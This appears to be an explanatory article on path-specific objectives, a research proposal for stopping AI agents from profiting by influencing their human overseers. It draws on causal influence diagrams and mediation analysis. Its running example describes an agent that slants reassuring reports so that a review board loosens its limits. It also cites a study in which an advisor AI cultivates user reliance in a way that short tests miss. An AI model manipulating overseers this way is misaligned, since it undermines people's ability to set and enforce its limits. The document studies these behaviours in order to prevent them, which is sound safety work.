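# Path-specific objectives that ignore effects flowing through human overseers

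## How an AI system can gain by influencing the people who set its limits

Path-specific objectives are a proposal from AI safety research for a problem that arises when an AI system can affect its overseers, the people who write, approve or revise its limits. For example, an engineer who caps the power that a controller may draw is an overseer, and so is the committee that later raises the cap.

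An AI system that pursues a goal under limits set by human overseers can score higher by working better within those limits or by getting the overseers to loosen them. If the system can easily get them to do so, even carefully written limits give little protection.

### Limits that people can revise

The problem is clearest in guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds around three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including people. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to predict the system's effects, checks them against the specification, and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can audit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on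 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both designing systems guaranteed to meet their specifications and verifying that they do.

The guarantee is only as good as the specification, and people decide what the specification contains. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann describes teams of humans and AI systems that write specifications together and update them as they learn more. Ammann adds that as proof search grows in scale, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so humans need to audit these most carefully.

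AI systems can help write the limits they are meant to obey. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and generate cases where two candidates differ. ARIA gives assistants that help write and review specifications as an example of what its programme might build. Something similar has already happened outside formal verification. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a prose document that describes how Claude should behave, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on Claude's conduct but also regards it as a work in progress, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. Co-authorship is a long way from manipulation, but it does create a causal route from what a model writes, through the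 people who read it, to the rules for later models.

The world model has to include the effects an AI system can have through its overseers. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and they expect it will often have to describe human behaviour. If the overseers' decisions change what the system is allowed to do next month, a world model that leaves them out will give wrong predictions. But a system that plans with an accurate model of its overseers can also find plans that work by changing their minds.

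### A plant, a review board and two reports

Suppose an AI agent runs a plant, and a review board limits the plant's output to 60 units a day. Today the agent must send the board a report. A plain report describes the plant as it is and takes little effort, so the plant produces its full 60 units. A slanted report takes longer because the agent has to select and arrange the most reassuring readings, so the plant produces only 55.

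Overnight the board either keeps the limit at 60 or relaxes it to 100. Tomorrow the plant produces up to that limit. The board relaxes the limit with probability 0.1 after a plain report and 0.8 after a slanted one.

| Report | Output today | Chance of a relaxed limit | Expected output tomorrow | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 0.1 | 64 | 124 |
| Slanted | 55 | 0.8 | 92 | 147 |

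Tomorrow's expected output is averaged over the board's two choices. It is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64 after a plain report and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92 after a slanted one. An agent that maximises total output slants the report because it gives up 5 units today and gains an expected 28 tomorrow.

The agent's objective counts only units of output, so the board matters only because its decision affects output. The agent also breaks no rule. Suppose the safety specification requires that output never exceed the board's current limit. The plant meets that requirement on both days whichever report the agent sends, so a verifier that checked only that requirement would pass an agent that slants its report.

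Which report scores higher depends heavily on how much the objective counts future output. If it covered today alone, the plain report would score higher, by 60 to 55. If it also counted tomorrow's output at a reduced weight, the slanted report would score higher once that weight exceeded 5/28, or about 0.18.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, found a similar switch for an AI system that can only give advice. In each round of Oberman's model, a person acts on the advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Messages that flatter the person or build dependence raise this probability, which decays when such messages stop. The system gains the person's approval round by round, so cultivating reliance means giving up some approval now to gain more later. In Oberman's worked example, the optimal adviser cultivates reliance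 in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round sessions, so a tester who ran only fifteen-round sessions would miss the behavior. The parallel with the plant is partial, since Oberman models how much advice a person follows and leaves changes in what the person wants to future work.

### Drawing the causes

Researchers use a structural causal model, a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, to identify exactly where the plant agent's gain comes from. The model consists of variables, functions that set each variable from its causes, and independent random inputs. All the randomness comes from those inputs, so anyone who knew their values could calculate every variable in turn. No variable can cause itself, even indirectly.

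In this form, the board's random input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The board relaxes the limit if the number is below 0.1 after a plain report, or below 0.8 after a slanted one. To study an intervention, such as a court order that fixes the limit at 100, the modeller replaces the function for the limit with the constant 100 and leaves the other functions unchanged.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes an agent. Some nodes represent the agent's decisions, others represent its utility, meaning the quantities whose sum it maximises, and the rest are ordinary variables. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it decides. The diagram doesn't specify how the agent decides. A policy is a rule that selects a decision based on what the agent observes, possibly with some randomness. Once the modeller supplies a policy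 and the functions that determine the other nodes, the diagram becomes a structural causal model, which determines the expected utility. An optimal policy maximises this expected utility.

The plant's diagram has one decision node, the report. Its two utility nodes are today's output and tomorrow's output, and the board's opinion and tomorrow's limit are ordinary variables. The arrows form two paths:

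- report → today's output
- report → **board's opinion** → tomorrow's limit → tomorrow's output (the path through the board)

Slanting the report loses the system 5 units along the short path and gains it 28 along the path through the board, so the system benefits from slanting only because of its effect on the board.

### Testing for an incentive

Earlier work on causal influence diagrams tested for an incentive by asking whether an agent would do better if it could set a variable to any value. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this test includes variables the agent can't influence. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive over whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if nothing the program does could cause a resignation. They proposed a narrower concept, the control incentive, which covers only what the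 agent's own decision can affect.

Tom Everitt and colleagues use the fuller name, instrumental control incentive, in *Agent Incentives* (2021). An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can change its utility by way of that variable. The formal version compares two expected utilities. Take a variable X, a situation c in which the agent might have to decide, and an alternative decision d. Write X(d) for the value that X would have taken under d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there are some c and d such that

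E[U with X at X(d) | c] ≠ E[U | c],

where U is total utility and E stands for the expected value. On the left-hand side, X and everything downstream of it behave as if the agent had chosen d. All the other effects of the agent's real decision stay as they are.

For the plant, the optimal policy is to slant the report, which gives an expected total of 147. If the board's opinion were instead what it would have been after a plain report, with today's output still at 55, the expected total would fall to 55 + 64 = 119. These totals differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the board's opinion.

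In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the comparison by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through the variable in question, and the second affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy can change the agent's utility.

An agent can have the incentive without acting on it. Suppose that slanting the report took so much time that today's output fell to 20. The slanted report would then bring an expected total of 20 + 92 = 112, less than the 124 from a plain one, so the optimal agent would report plainly. But the slanted report's effect on the board would still be worth 28 extra units to the agent. It reports plainly only because slanting takes too much time, and it would slant the report if it could do so quickly enough.

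Calculating these expectations requires probabilities that nobody is likely to know for a real board, but the graphical test in *Agent Incentives* requires only the diagram's arrows. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision to a utility node, with the variable either along the path or at its end.

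The board's opinion and tomorrow's limit both pass the test. The board's general temperament before the report arrives fails because the report cannot affect it, although that temperament may well affect the decision about the limit. The length of the board's minutes also fails, because it has no influence on output, even though a long report might increase it.

A designer can use this test to rule out the incentive from the causal structure alone, because no choice of functions or probabilities can produce it without such a path. If a path exists, the incentive is possible but still depends on those functions and probabilities. For example, if the board relaxed the limit with probability 0.1 whatever the report looked like, the agent would gain nothing by slanting it.

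Everitt and colleagues point out further limits of the test. It shows whether an incentive exists, but not how strong it is. It also covers one decision at a time, whereas most agents act repeatedly and among others who act too. An analyst can hold all the other decisions fixed, but this ignores how they would change in response, as a board's decisions would if it learned that the agent slants its reports. An analyst can also treat an agent's whole policy as one large decision, but this doesn't show which individual decision carries the incentive, and it works only with a single agent.

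The single-decision test can also miss cases such as the actor-critic system described by Everitt and colleagues, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's only objective is a high score. Because the critic learns to predict real reward, the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world to get reward, although it does not meet the single-decision definition.

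### Why penalties on bad influence fall short

The obvious remedy, lowering the agent's score when it influences the board badly, requires someone to define bad influence. Penalizing false statements would miss the slanted report, in which every sentence may be true. A penalty for any change in the board's opinion would also punish honest reports, because new information about the plant should sometimes change the board's mind.

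The remaining option is to score the board's opinions themselves and reward the system when the board ends up with the right ones. But nobody can write down what the right opinions are, such as how worried the board should be about running the plant at 100 units. If the designers could, they could set the limit themselves and would have little need of a board.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) raises the same difficulty for systems that recommend content. Such a system can do well by making its users' tastes more predictable. A designer who wanted to correct this through the reward would have to list the tastes that users ought to have. There may be no sound ethical ranking of people's beliefs and preferences, or it may be wrong to put one into code. Even if a ranking is possible, there may be good reason not to trust the designers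 to describe it.

A rough penalty is better than nothing only while the agent is not working around it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the plant's engineers penalised reports with too few warnings, the agent could hide the one important warning among forty unimportant ones. Oberman describes a case that is even harder to catch, in which a message builds a person's reliance while recommending what that person would have done anyway. This would not be detected by a check on how far each message shifts behaviour.

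The alternative is to leave the board's opinions unscored and change which effects of the agent's actions count toward its score. Jessica Taylor formalised an early version, based on an idea from Chris Olah, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. In it, an AI system maximises its reward but ignores any effect its action has through one chosen channel, such as the program that computes the reward. Farquhar and colleagues generalise this into the path-specific objective, which scores each action as if the overseers had stayed as they would have been without it, so the agent gains nothing by influencing them.

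## How causal inference separates the paths of an effect

A designer who wants to leave the path through the board out of an agent's score has to know how much of the slanted report's effect travels along that path. Statisticians study this kind of question with mediation analysis, which they have mostly used to find out how medical treatments work. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined its central quantity in 1992, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) extended the idea to any chosen set of paths.

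### Total, direct and indirect effects

Each effect compares a new value of a cause, x, with a reference value, x₀. In the plant, x is the slanted report, x₀ is the plain one, and the outcome, Y, is total output over the two days. A mediator, M, is a variable that the cause affects and that in turn affects the outcome. Here it is the board's opinion, which for simplicity either favours relaxing the limit or doesn't.

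Write Y(x) for the outcome if the cause is x, and Y(x, m) for the outcome if, in addition, someone fixes the mediator at m. Pearl's definitions are then:

- **Total effect:** E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x₀)]
- **Controlled direct effect at m:** E[Y(x, m)] − E[Y(x₀, m)]
- **Natural direct effect:** E[Y(x, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]
- **Natural indirect effect:** E[Y(x₀, M(x))] − E[Y(x₀)]

The two natural effects contain a nested counterfactual, which is the value a variable would take if one of its causes were what it would have been under another action. In Y(x, M(x₀)), the inner term M(x₀) is the board's opinion after a plain report. The whole expression is the plant's output if the agent slanted the report but the board held the opinion it would have held after a plain one.

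The board's random number makes this concrete. Its two thresholds for relaxing the limit, 0.1 and 0.8, leave three cases to consider.

| Board's number | Probability | Plain report | Slanted report | Slanted, board responds as if plain | Plain, board responds as if slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0.1 | 160 | 155 | 155 | 160 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 120 | 155 | 115 | 160 |
| Above 0.8 | 0.2 | 120 | 115 | 115 | 120 |
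| Average | | 124 | 147 | 119 | 152 |

The total effect of slanting is 147 − 124 = +23. The natural direct effect is 119 − 124 = −5, the output lost while the agent prepares the report. The natural indirect effect, which travels through the board, is 152 − 124 = +28. The controlled direct effect is also −5, whether a court order fixes the limit at 60 or at 100.

The natural and controlled direct effects agree here, but they measure different things. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the side effect wants to know how well the drug would work without it. The natural direct effect measures this by giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. The controlled direct effect does not, because it fixes everyone's aspirin at one dose, and people also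 get headaches for other reasons. Similarly, the natural direct effect leaves the board free to relax the limit for its own reasons, as the board does one time in ten after a plain report.

Pearl also mentions a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor. The firm needs to know what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction, which is again a natural direct effect.

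### When the parts do not add up

In the plant, the two path effects, −5 and +28, add up to the total effect of +23. They do so because slanting the report loses 5 units whatever the board decides, and a relaxed limit adds 40 units tomorrow whichever report the agent prepared.

Suppose instead that slanting the report also takes time away from maintenance, so that tomorrow the plant can produce at most 80 units even under a relaxed limit. Expected output with a slanted report is now 55 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 131 units, and the total effect falls to +7. If the board responded as it would to a plain report, expected output would be 55 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 = 117, so the natural direct effect is −7. The natural indirect effect is still +28, because it is calculated using the board's response to a slanted report but the maintenance that goes with a plain one. The two natural effects therefore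 add up to +21, although the total effect is +7.

The missing −14 comes from an interaction between the paths. Slanting raises the probability of a relaxed limit by 0.7, but skipping the maintenance makes that limit worth 20 units less. The path through the board is therefore worth 28 units if the maintenance is done and 14 if it is skipped.

Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from x back to x₀. In this version of the plant, that is −7 − (−14) = 7. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

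An interaction can even account for the whole effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the untreated patient takes no aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, although the treatment works. Anyone who leaves out a path must therefore decide whether to leave out its interactions too. A score based on the natural direct effect leaves out both.

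### Effects along chosen paths

Pearl's general definition covers any graph and any choice of paths, and Farquhar and colleagues build their objective on it. It creates an altered copy of the causal model in four steps:

1. Choose the arrows that make up the paths to count.
2. For each variable, separate the inputs that arrive along chosen arrows from those that arrive along other arrows.
3. Let the inputs along chosen arrows respond to the new action. Give every other input the value it would have had under the reference action, with the same random inputs.
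4. Calculate the outcome in this altered model under the new action, and subtract the outcome under the reference action.

If the designer chooses only the arrow from the report to today's output, today's output responds to the slanted report and falls from 60 to 55. The board forms its opinion from the plain report, and tomorrow's limit and output follow from that opinion, so the effect is −5. If the designer instead chooses the arrows through the board, today's output stays at 60 while the board responds to the slanted report, and the effect is +28.

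The procedure is less obvious when paths share a variable. Suppose that the board sets the limit partly by a formula that uses the readings in the report, so the report also affects the limit directly. Suppose too that a confident board sends fewer inspectors to interrupt the work, so its opinion also affects output directly. The path report → opinion → limit → output then requires these calculations:

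- opinion = f(slanted report)
- limit = g(opinion, plain report)
- output = h(limit, opinion after a plain report)

The calculation uses two values of the board's opinion, because the limit depends on its opinion after a slanted report and the inspections depend on its opinion after a plain one. A variable like this, on both a counted and an excluded path, is called a recanting witness, and it prevents us from estimating the path-specific effect.

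### Deciding which paths should count

Medical researchers often want a direct effect because it is more stable than the total effect. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, and Pearl discuss a birth-control pill that raises the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) through a chemical in the blood, but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. The total effect depends on how likely a woman is to become pregnant, so it differs between populations. Pearl argues that the direct effect carries over between populations because it reflects a stable biological relationship.

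In research on fairness, the choice of paths is a moral or legal matter. Pearl cites a 1996 US appeals court ruling on employment discrimination. The court's test was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or religion and everything else had been the same. "Everything else" includes qualifications, which gender may have affected, so the test describes a natural direct effect.

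A dispute over admissions at Berkeley shows why the path matters. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, women had a slightly higher acceptance rate. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call department choice a resolving variable if people accept gender's influence on it as non-discriminatory. Any path from gender to the decision that does not pass through a resolving variable counts as unresolved discrimination. They also prove that statistical associations are not in general enough to determine whether a prediction has unresolved discrimination, because two different causal graphs can produce the same data.

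*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths. Nabi and Shpitser point out that the same path can be acceptable for one job and unacceptable for another. For example, a physical fitness test may be a fair reason to prefer one applicant for construction work, but not for accounting. Their method changes the statistical model as little as possible while keeping the disallowed effect within a chosen range, which can be zero.

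This method discards information about the individual because it averages over the variables that carry the unfair influence. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct those variables instead. Their method infers an applicant's individual random inputs from the applicant's data, then recalculates the decision with gender at a baseline value along the unfair paths only. This keeps the rest of the information in the applicant's data.

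None of these methods can determine which paths are unfair. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), which extends the approach from predictions to decisions, leaves that choice to the method's users, who are expected to need input from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public. Similarly, someone has to decide that output the plant agent gains through the board should not count.

### Choosing treatments by one path

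The fairness methods mostly correct a prediction or a decision rule. An agent would instead use path-specific effects to choose actions, and medical researchers have tried using them to choose treatments. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, applied the idea to data on more than 50,000 HIV patients in Nigeria. A drug that works well chemically may also have side effects that lead patients to skip doses. A rule that chooses drugs by their total effect combines the chemical effect with the effect of skipped doses.

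Nabi and colleagues, building on the general theory in *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017), looked for the rule f that maximises

E[Y(f(W), M(a₀))],

where W is the patient's history and f(W) is the treatment the rule selects. M(a₀) stands for the side effects and the adherence (how reliably the patient takes the drug) that would have occurred under a reference treatment a₀. The outcome Y was the logarithm of the patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune function, after a year with two treatment decisions. The researchers searched for the best rule in several ways and compared it with the best rule for the total effect.

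Using Q-learning, a method that works backwards from the last decision, the experiment estimated an average outcome of 7.34 for the path-specific rule, compared with 6.89 for the total-effect rule and 5.64 in the original data. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two rules were wide, at 6.10 to 7.55 and 5.82 to 7.12. In a simpler analysis with one decision and a different method, the path-specific rule scored lower than the total-effect rule, with 5.62 compared with 5.79. The experiment shows that researchers can compute such rules from real records, but it is weak evidence that the rules differ much in quality.

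An estimate of 7.34, even if precise, assumes that patients would tolerate and take the selected drug as they would have the reference drug. Real patients would still have the selected drug's side effects, so the estimate is not a forecast for the clinic. Similarly, a slanted report at the plant would score 119 when the score leaves out the path through the board, although the plant would produce 147 units on average.

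### Quantities that no experiment can show

That figure of 119 describes a board that receives a slanted report but responds as if it had received a plain one. To observe this directly, an experimenter would have to send the plain report, record the board's response, go back in time, send the slanted report and impose the recorded response. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) call such quantities cross-world because they give the same cause two values at once.

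Inside a structural causal model, this is no obstacle. Once the board's random number is known, so is its response to either report. Pearl also showed how to calculate the natural direct effect from ordinary averages if the model has only the cause, the mediator and the outcome, with independent random inputs:

Σₘ (E[Y | x, m] − E[Y | x₀, m]) · P(m | x₀).

This averages the controlled direct effects at each value of the mediator, weighting each by how often that value occurs under the reference action. In the plant with skipped maintenance, the direct effect of slanting is −5 units if the limit stays at 60 and −25 if it rises to 100. The weighted average is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−25) = −7, as before.

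The formula requires the mediator's value under the reference action to be statistically independent of what the outcome would be under the new action at each fixed value of the mediator. Researchers dispute whether real systems meet this condition. Robins and colleagues described two hypothetical medical studies in which it fails undetectably.

Some people in a poor region join a randomised trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, while others can buy it in local shops. The drug sometimes causes an immune reaction that damages eyesight, and only people in the trial can go to a clinic that treats it. People also differ in how readily they accept medical care, which nobody records.

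Outside the trial there is no clinic, so this readiness affects who takes ivermectin but has no other effect on eyesight. Inside the trial, chance determines who takes ivermectin, and readiness affects only who accepts the clinic's treatment. Neither group shows any sign of a hidden common cause of drug-taking and eyesight. But the natural direct effect of joining the trial combines people's drug-taking outside it with the clinic's treatment inside it, and readiness affects both, so Pearl's formula gives the wrong answer. An experiment that randomised both trial membership and ivermectin would not reveal the error.

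Without the cross-world condition, the data may give only a range of possible values. Suppose that preparing a slanted report leaves the plant with a 0.2 probability of breaking down tomorrow under the old limit and 0.5 under a relaxed one, and that the board relaxes the limit with probability 0.1 after a plain report. If a slanted report were prepared but the board responded as it would to a plain one, Pearl's formula would put the probability of a breakdown at 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. The weaker assumptions that Robins and colleagues prefer allow any probability from 0.1 to 0.3.

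### Splitting the cause into components

Robins and colleagues propose replacing the cross-world quantity with an experiment that someone could run. They noticed that when Pearl explains why natural direct effects matter, his examples involve changing part of the treatment, with no need to control the mediator. Their own example uses nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other components of a cigarette cause heart attacks without affecting blood pressure. The cross-world quantity is the rate of heart attacks among smokers who have the blood pressure they would have had without smoking. Under these assumptions, it equals the rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes.

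Researchers can predict that rate from existing data on smokers and people who have quit, provided that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. Once nicotine-free cigarettes are on sale, a trial can test the prediction. A full trial would have four groups, one for each combination of nicotine and the other components. Statisticians call the effects of such components separable effects. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) describes how chemotherapy might be split into one component that causes toxicity and another that affects survival by killing cancer cells.

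The method depends on finding components of the treatment that act along separate paths. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) gives knee surgery as a difficult case. The quality of the artificial knee and the skill of the surgeon are separate components, but both probably affect the mediator, walking speed. The paper concludes that no approach to mediation is best in general. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) objects that when the treatment also affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, splitting the treatment changes the question and no longer measures mediation.

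Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, change the information that travels along each arrow instead of splitting the treatment. They can estimate their effects even with a recanting witness. But their method draws new random inputs for the altered copy of the model, so it describes how a similar board might respond rather than how this board would have responded on this occasion.

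### Splitting a message to overseers

The plant's report has two components that are easy to separate. The time the agent spends preparing a slanted report lowers output, and the document itself changes the board's mind. A clerk could replace the agent's report with one written by someone else before it reaches the board.

| Report the agent prepares | Report the board receives | Expected total |
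|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 124 |
| Slanted | Slanted | 147 |
| Slanted | Plain | 119 |
| Plain | Slanted | 152 |

Normal operation produces only the first two rows. With the clerk's help, the plant's engineers could also measure the 119 in an ordinary experiment, without asking how one board would respond to two reports at once.

Swapping the document isolates the path through the board only under two conditions. First, the agent's preparation must affect the board only through the document. This fails if the board notices that today's output has fallen to 55 and starts to worry. Second, the document must affect output only through the board. This fails if the plant's operators also read it and run the machines harder because it is reassuring, since the swap would then change their behaviour too.

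Many useful messages cannot be split like this because the people they inform also set the limits. Suppose the chair of the board also runs the night shift and reads in the report that a valve on one of the tanks is holding. This helps the chair run the shift safely but also makes the chair more willing to relax the limit. A clerk could remove the reassuring adjectives, but the fact about the valve would still affect both how the chair runs the shift and how willing the chair is to relax the limit. The designer would then have to rely on the nested counterfactual and its untestable assumption, or assign running the plant and setting its limits to different people.

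## Building an objective that leaves out the path through overseers

The nested counterfactual lets a designer score even a message that no clerk could split into parts. Each action is scored by the outcome that would follow if the agent took it but the overseers responded as they would have to a different action. Farquhar and colleagues build a training objective from this idea. The designer divides the world into a part that the agent may use to raise its score and a protected part that it may not, then scores each action as if it had no effect on the protected part.

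### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues call the protected part the delicate state and the rest the robust state. At the plant, the board's opinion is delicate, while the machinery and today's output are robust.

A delicate state has two properties. It is subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and it is manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily cause harm through it. A state can be subtle for five reasons. Two of them came up with users' tastes: there may be no acceptable ranking of its values, or people may not trust the designers to describe one. The other three are:

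- The designers can write the right reward but can't enforce it. For example, an agent that rewrites the program that computes its reward can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
- The law forbids the reward. A trading system that earns a reward for moving the price of an asset may be manipulating the market.
- The designers leave the state unrewarded because of its role in a larger system, much as judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

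The last of these applies to the plant's board, whose review is worth little if the agent under review profits from a favourable verdict.

Here, an agent influences a state "deliberately" if it has an instrumental control incentive over that state and does influence it. Designers can apply this definition to any kind of agent because it does not depend on the agent's internal workings.

Removing the incentive makes people safer only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions with other aims are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but not when someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet.

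They also draw a comparison with computer security. Software that makes users type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. A secret password would stop both. The path-specific objective suits states that accidents rarely harm but an attacker easily could, like the project protected only by its name. People's political beliefs may be an example, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. But it is hard to prove that a state is stable against accidents, and a single harmful accident is enough to show that it isn't.

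### Cutting the arrows into the delicate state

The formal setting is a factored Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the state has separate components. Each step t has a robust state Sₜ, a delicate state Zₜ, an action Aₜ and a reward Rₜ. Each part of the state can affect the other's next value and the reward. The agent observes both parts before it acts.

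To score the action at step t, the designer removes two sets of arrows from the causal graph, from that step onwards:

- the arrows from each action to the next delicate state
- the arrows from each robust state to the next delicate state

All the other arrows stay, so the delicate state still changes over time, affects the robust state and the reward, and informs the agent's decisions.

Removing only the arrows from actions would leave an indirect path through the board. Suppose the board also watches the plant's daily output. The agent could then push the machines hard for a day to impress the board, even if its reports had no effect. With both sets of arrows removed, a day of high output adds only that day's output to the agent's score.

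The designer must also put every relevant variable on the delicate side. Suppose only the board's opinion is delicate, but the board sets the limit partly by a formula that uses the readings in the report. If slanted readings raise the chance of a relaxed limit by 0.2 through the formula alone, slanting gains 0.2 × 40 = 8 units tomorrow and loses 5 today, which is still a net gain of 3. The designer can prevent this by making the limit delicate too.

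*Agent Incentives* proposed a simpler design of this kind for a system that recommends posts. The designers reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than for real clicks. The system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still has an incentive to offer posts that the user would like. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click if earlier posts had not affected their opinions.

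### The definition and why it works

Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective for an action a in Definition 5.1. It requires the graph with its remaining arrows, a default action ā, and the policy π that the agent currently expects to follow for its later decisions. Once π determines the later decisions, only one decision is left, so both Pearl's path-specific effect and the graphical test for incentives apply.

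The objective is the effect of a on total utility, compared with ā, along the remaining arrows. Write U(a, Z(ā)) for total utility if the agent takes a but the delicate state develops as it would have under ā. The objective is then

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā),

with the same random inputs in both terms. At the plant, this is the natural direct effect of slanting the report.

Proposition 1 establishes that an agent trained on this objective has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state, and that its score is U(a, Z(ā)) apart from a constant. The proof has three steps:

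1. Once the designer has removed both sets of arrows, no directed path leads from the current action to any later delicate state. An instrumental control incentive requires such a path, so the altered graph allows none.
2. In Pearl's procedure, every input along a removed arrow takes the value it would have had under ā. The later delicate states therefore develop exactly as they would have under ā, while the rest of the model responds to a as usual. The term U(ā) is the same whichever action the agent considers, so dropping it does not change the ranking.
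3. An agent that does best on the path-specific objective therefore does best on ordinary total utility in the altered model. Its incentives are those of the altered graph, even though the real environment would reward influence.

The proposition covers what the agent gains from its effects on people, but it doesn't remove those effects. The real board still reads the real report and may change its opinion.

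Over several steps, a robust variable such as today's output can affect utility both directly and through the board, which makes it a recanting witness. Designers therefore calculate the score in a simulation, where they know the functions and random inputs, instead of estimating it from experiments alone.

### The procedure applied to the plant

In practice, designers and agent would go through these steps:

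1. Choose the delicate variables.
2. Choose a baseline, such as a default action or policy.
3. Starting from the real current state, simulate how the delicate variables would develop under the baseline.
4. Score each available action by the total reward it would bring if the delicate variables took their simulated values.
5. Take the action with the highest score.
6. Observe the real state, including the delicate variables, and return to step 3.

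The simulated values in step 3 must not depend on the action under consideration, even indirectly, or the incentive to slant the report returns. If the designer used the board's real response to each report, step 4 would give the ordinary total and the agent would do so again.

Suppose the baseline at the plant is a plain report. The objective then assigns both reports the same 0.1 chance of a relaxed limit and the same expected output tomorrow, 64 units.

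| Report | Output today | Output tomorrow in the score | Score | Real expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 64 | 124 | 124 |
| Slanted | 55 | 64 | 119 | 147 |

The plain report now has the higher score, so the agent sends it. The plant loses 23 units of expected output as a result. This loss is intentional, because the designers never wanted output gained by reassuring the board.

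The plain report also scores 5 units more in each individual case, whatever random number the board draws. Holding the random inputs fixed like this is a standard technique in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method, counterfactually-guided policy search, which infers the random inputs behind an observed run, substitutes a different action and simulates the result. Both runs use the same random inputs, so any difference between them comes from the action.

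*Look Back* (2026) tested a learning method based on such comparisons. With true counterfactuals, the method learned faster and more steadily than the alternatives as the environment became noisier. With a learned counterfactual model, it did about as well and used fewer real interactions. For a review board, however, nobody has true counterfactuals to check the model against.

The agent does not need to see everything in the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers who know the part of the state hidden from the agent, which usually includes a board's opinion, can still calculate the score during training.

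### Using an opening without making one

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the objective in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is slow and earns a small reward. A person is standing beside a river on the faster, shorter way, and the agent can push them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
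| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Push the person | Reward 0, and the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

An agent that maximises ordinary reward pushes the person, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate. When it considers a push, it scores the result as if the person stayed on the path, so the short way remains blocked and the push gains nothing. It takes the long way and earns 1.

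The designers could also have prevented the push with a penalty. With a penalty of 11, pushing and then taking the short way would earn −1. Such a penalty is easy to write when the harm is a person in a river, but not when it is a subtle change in somebody's opinion. The simple case serves as a check on the path-specific agent, which behaves as it would under the penalty even though it was never given one.

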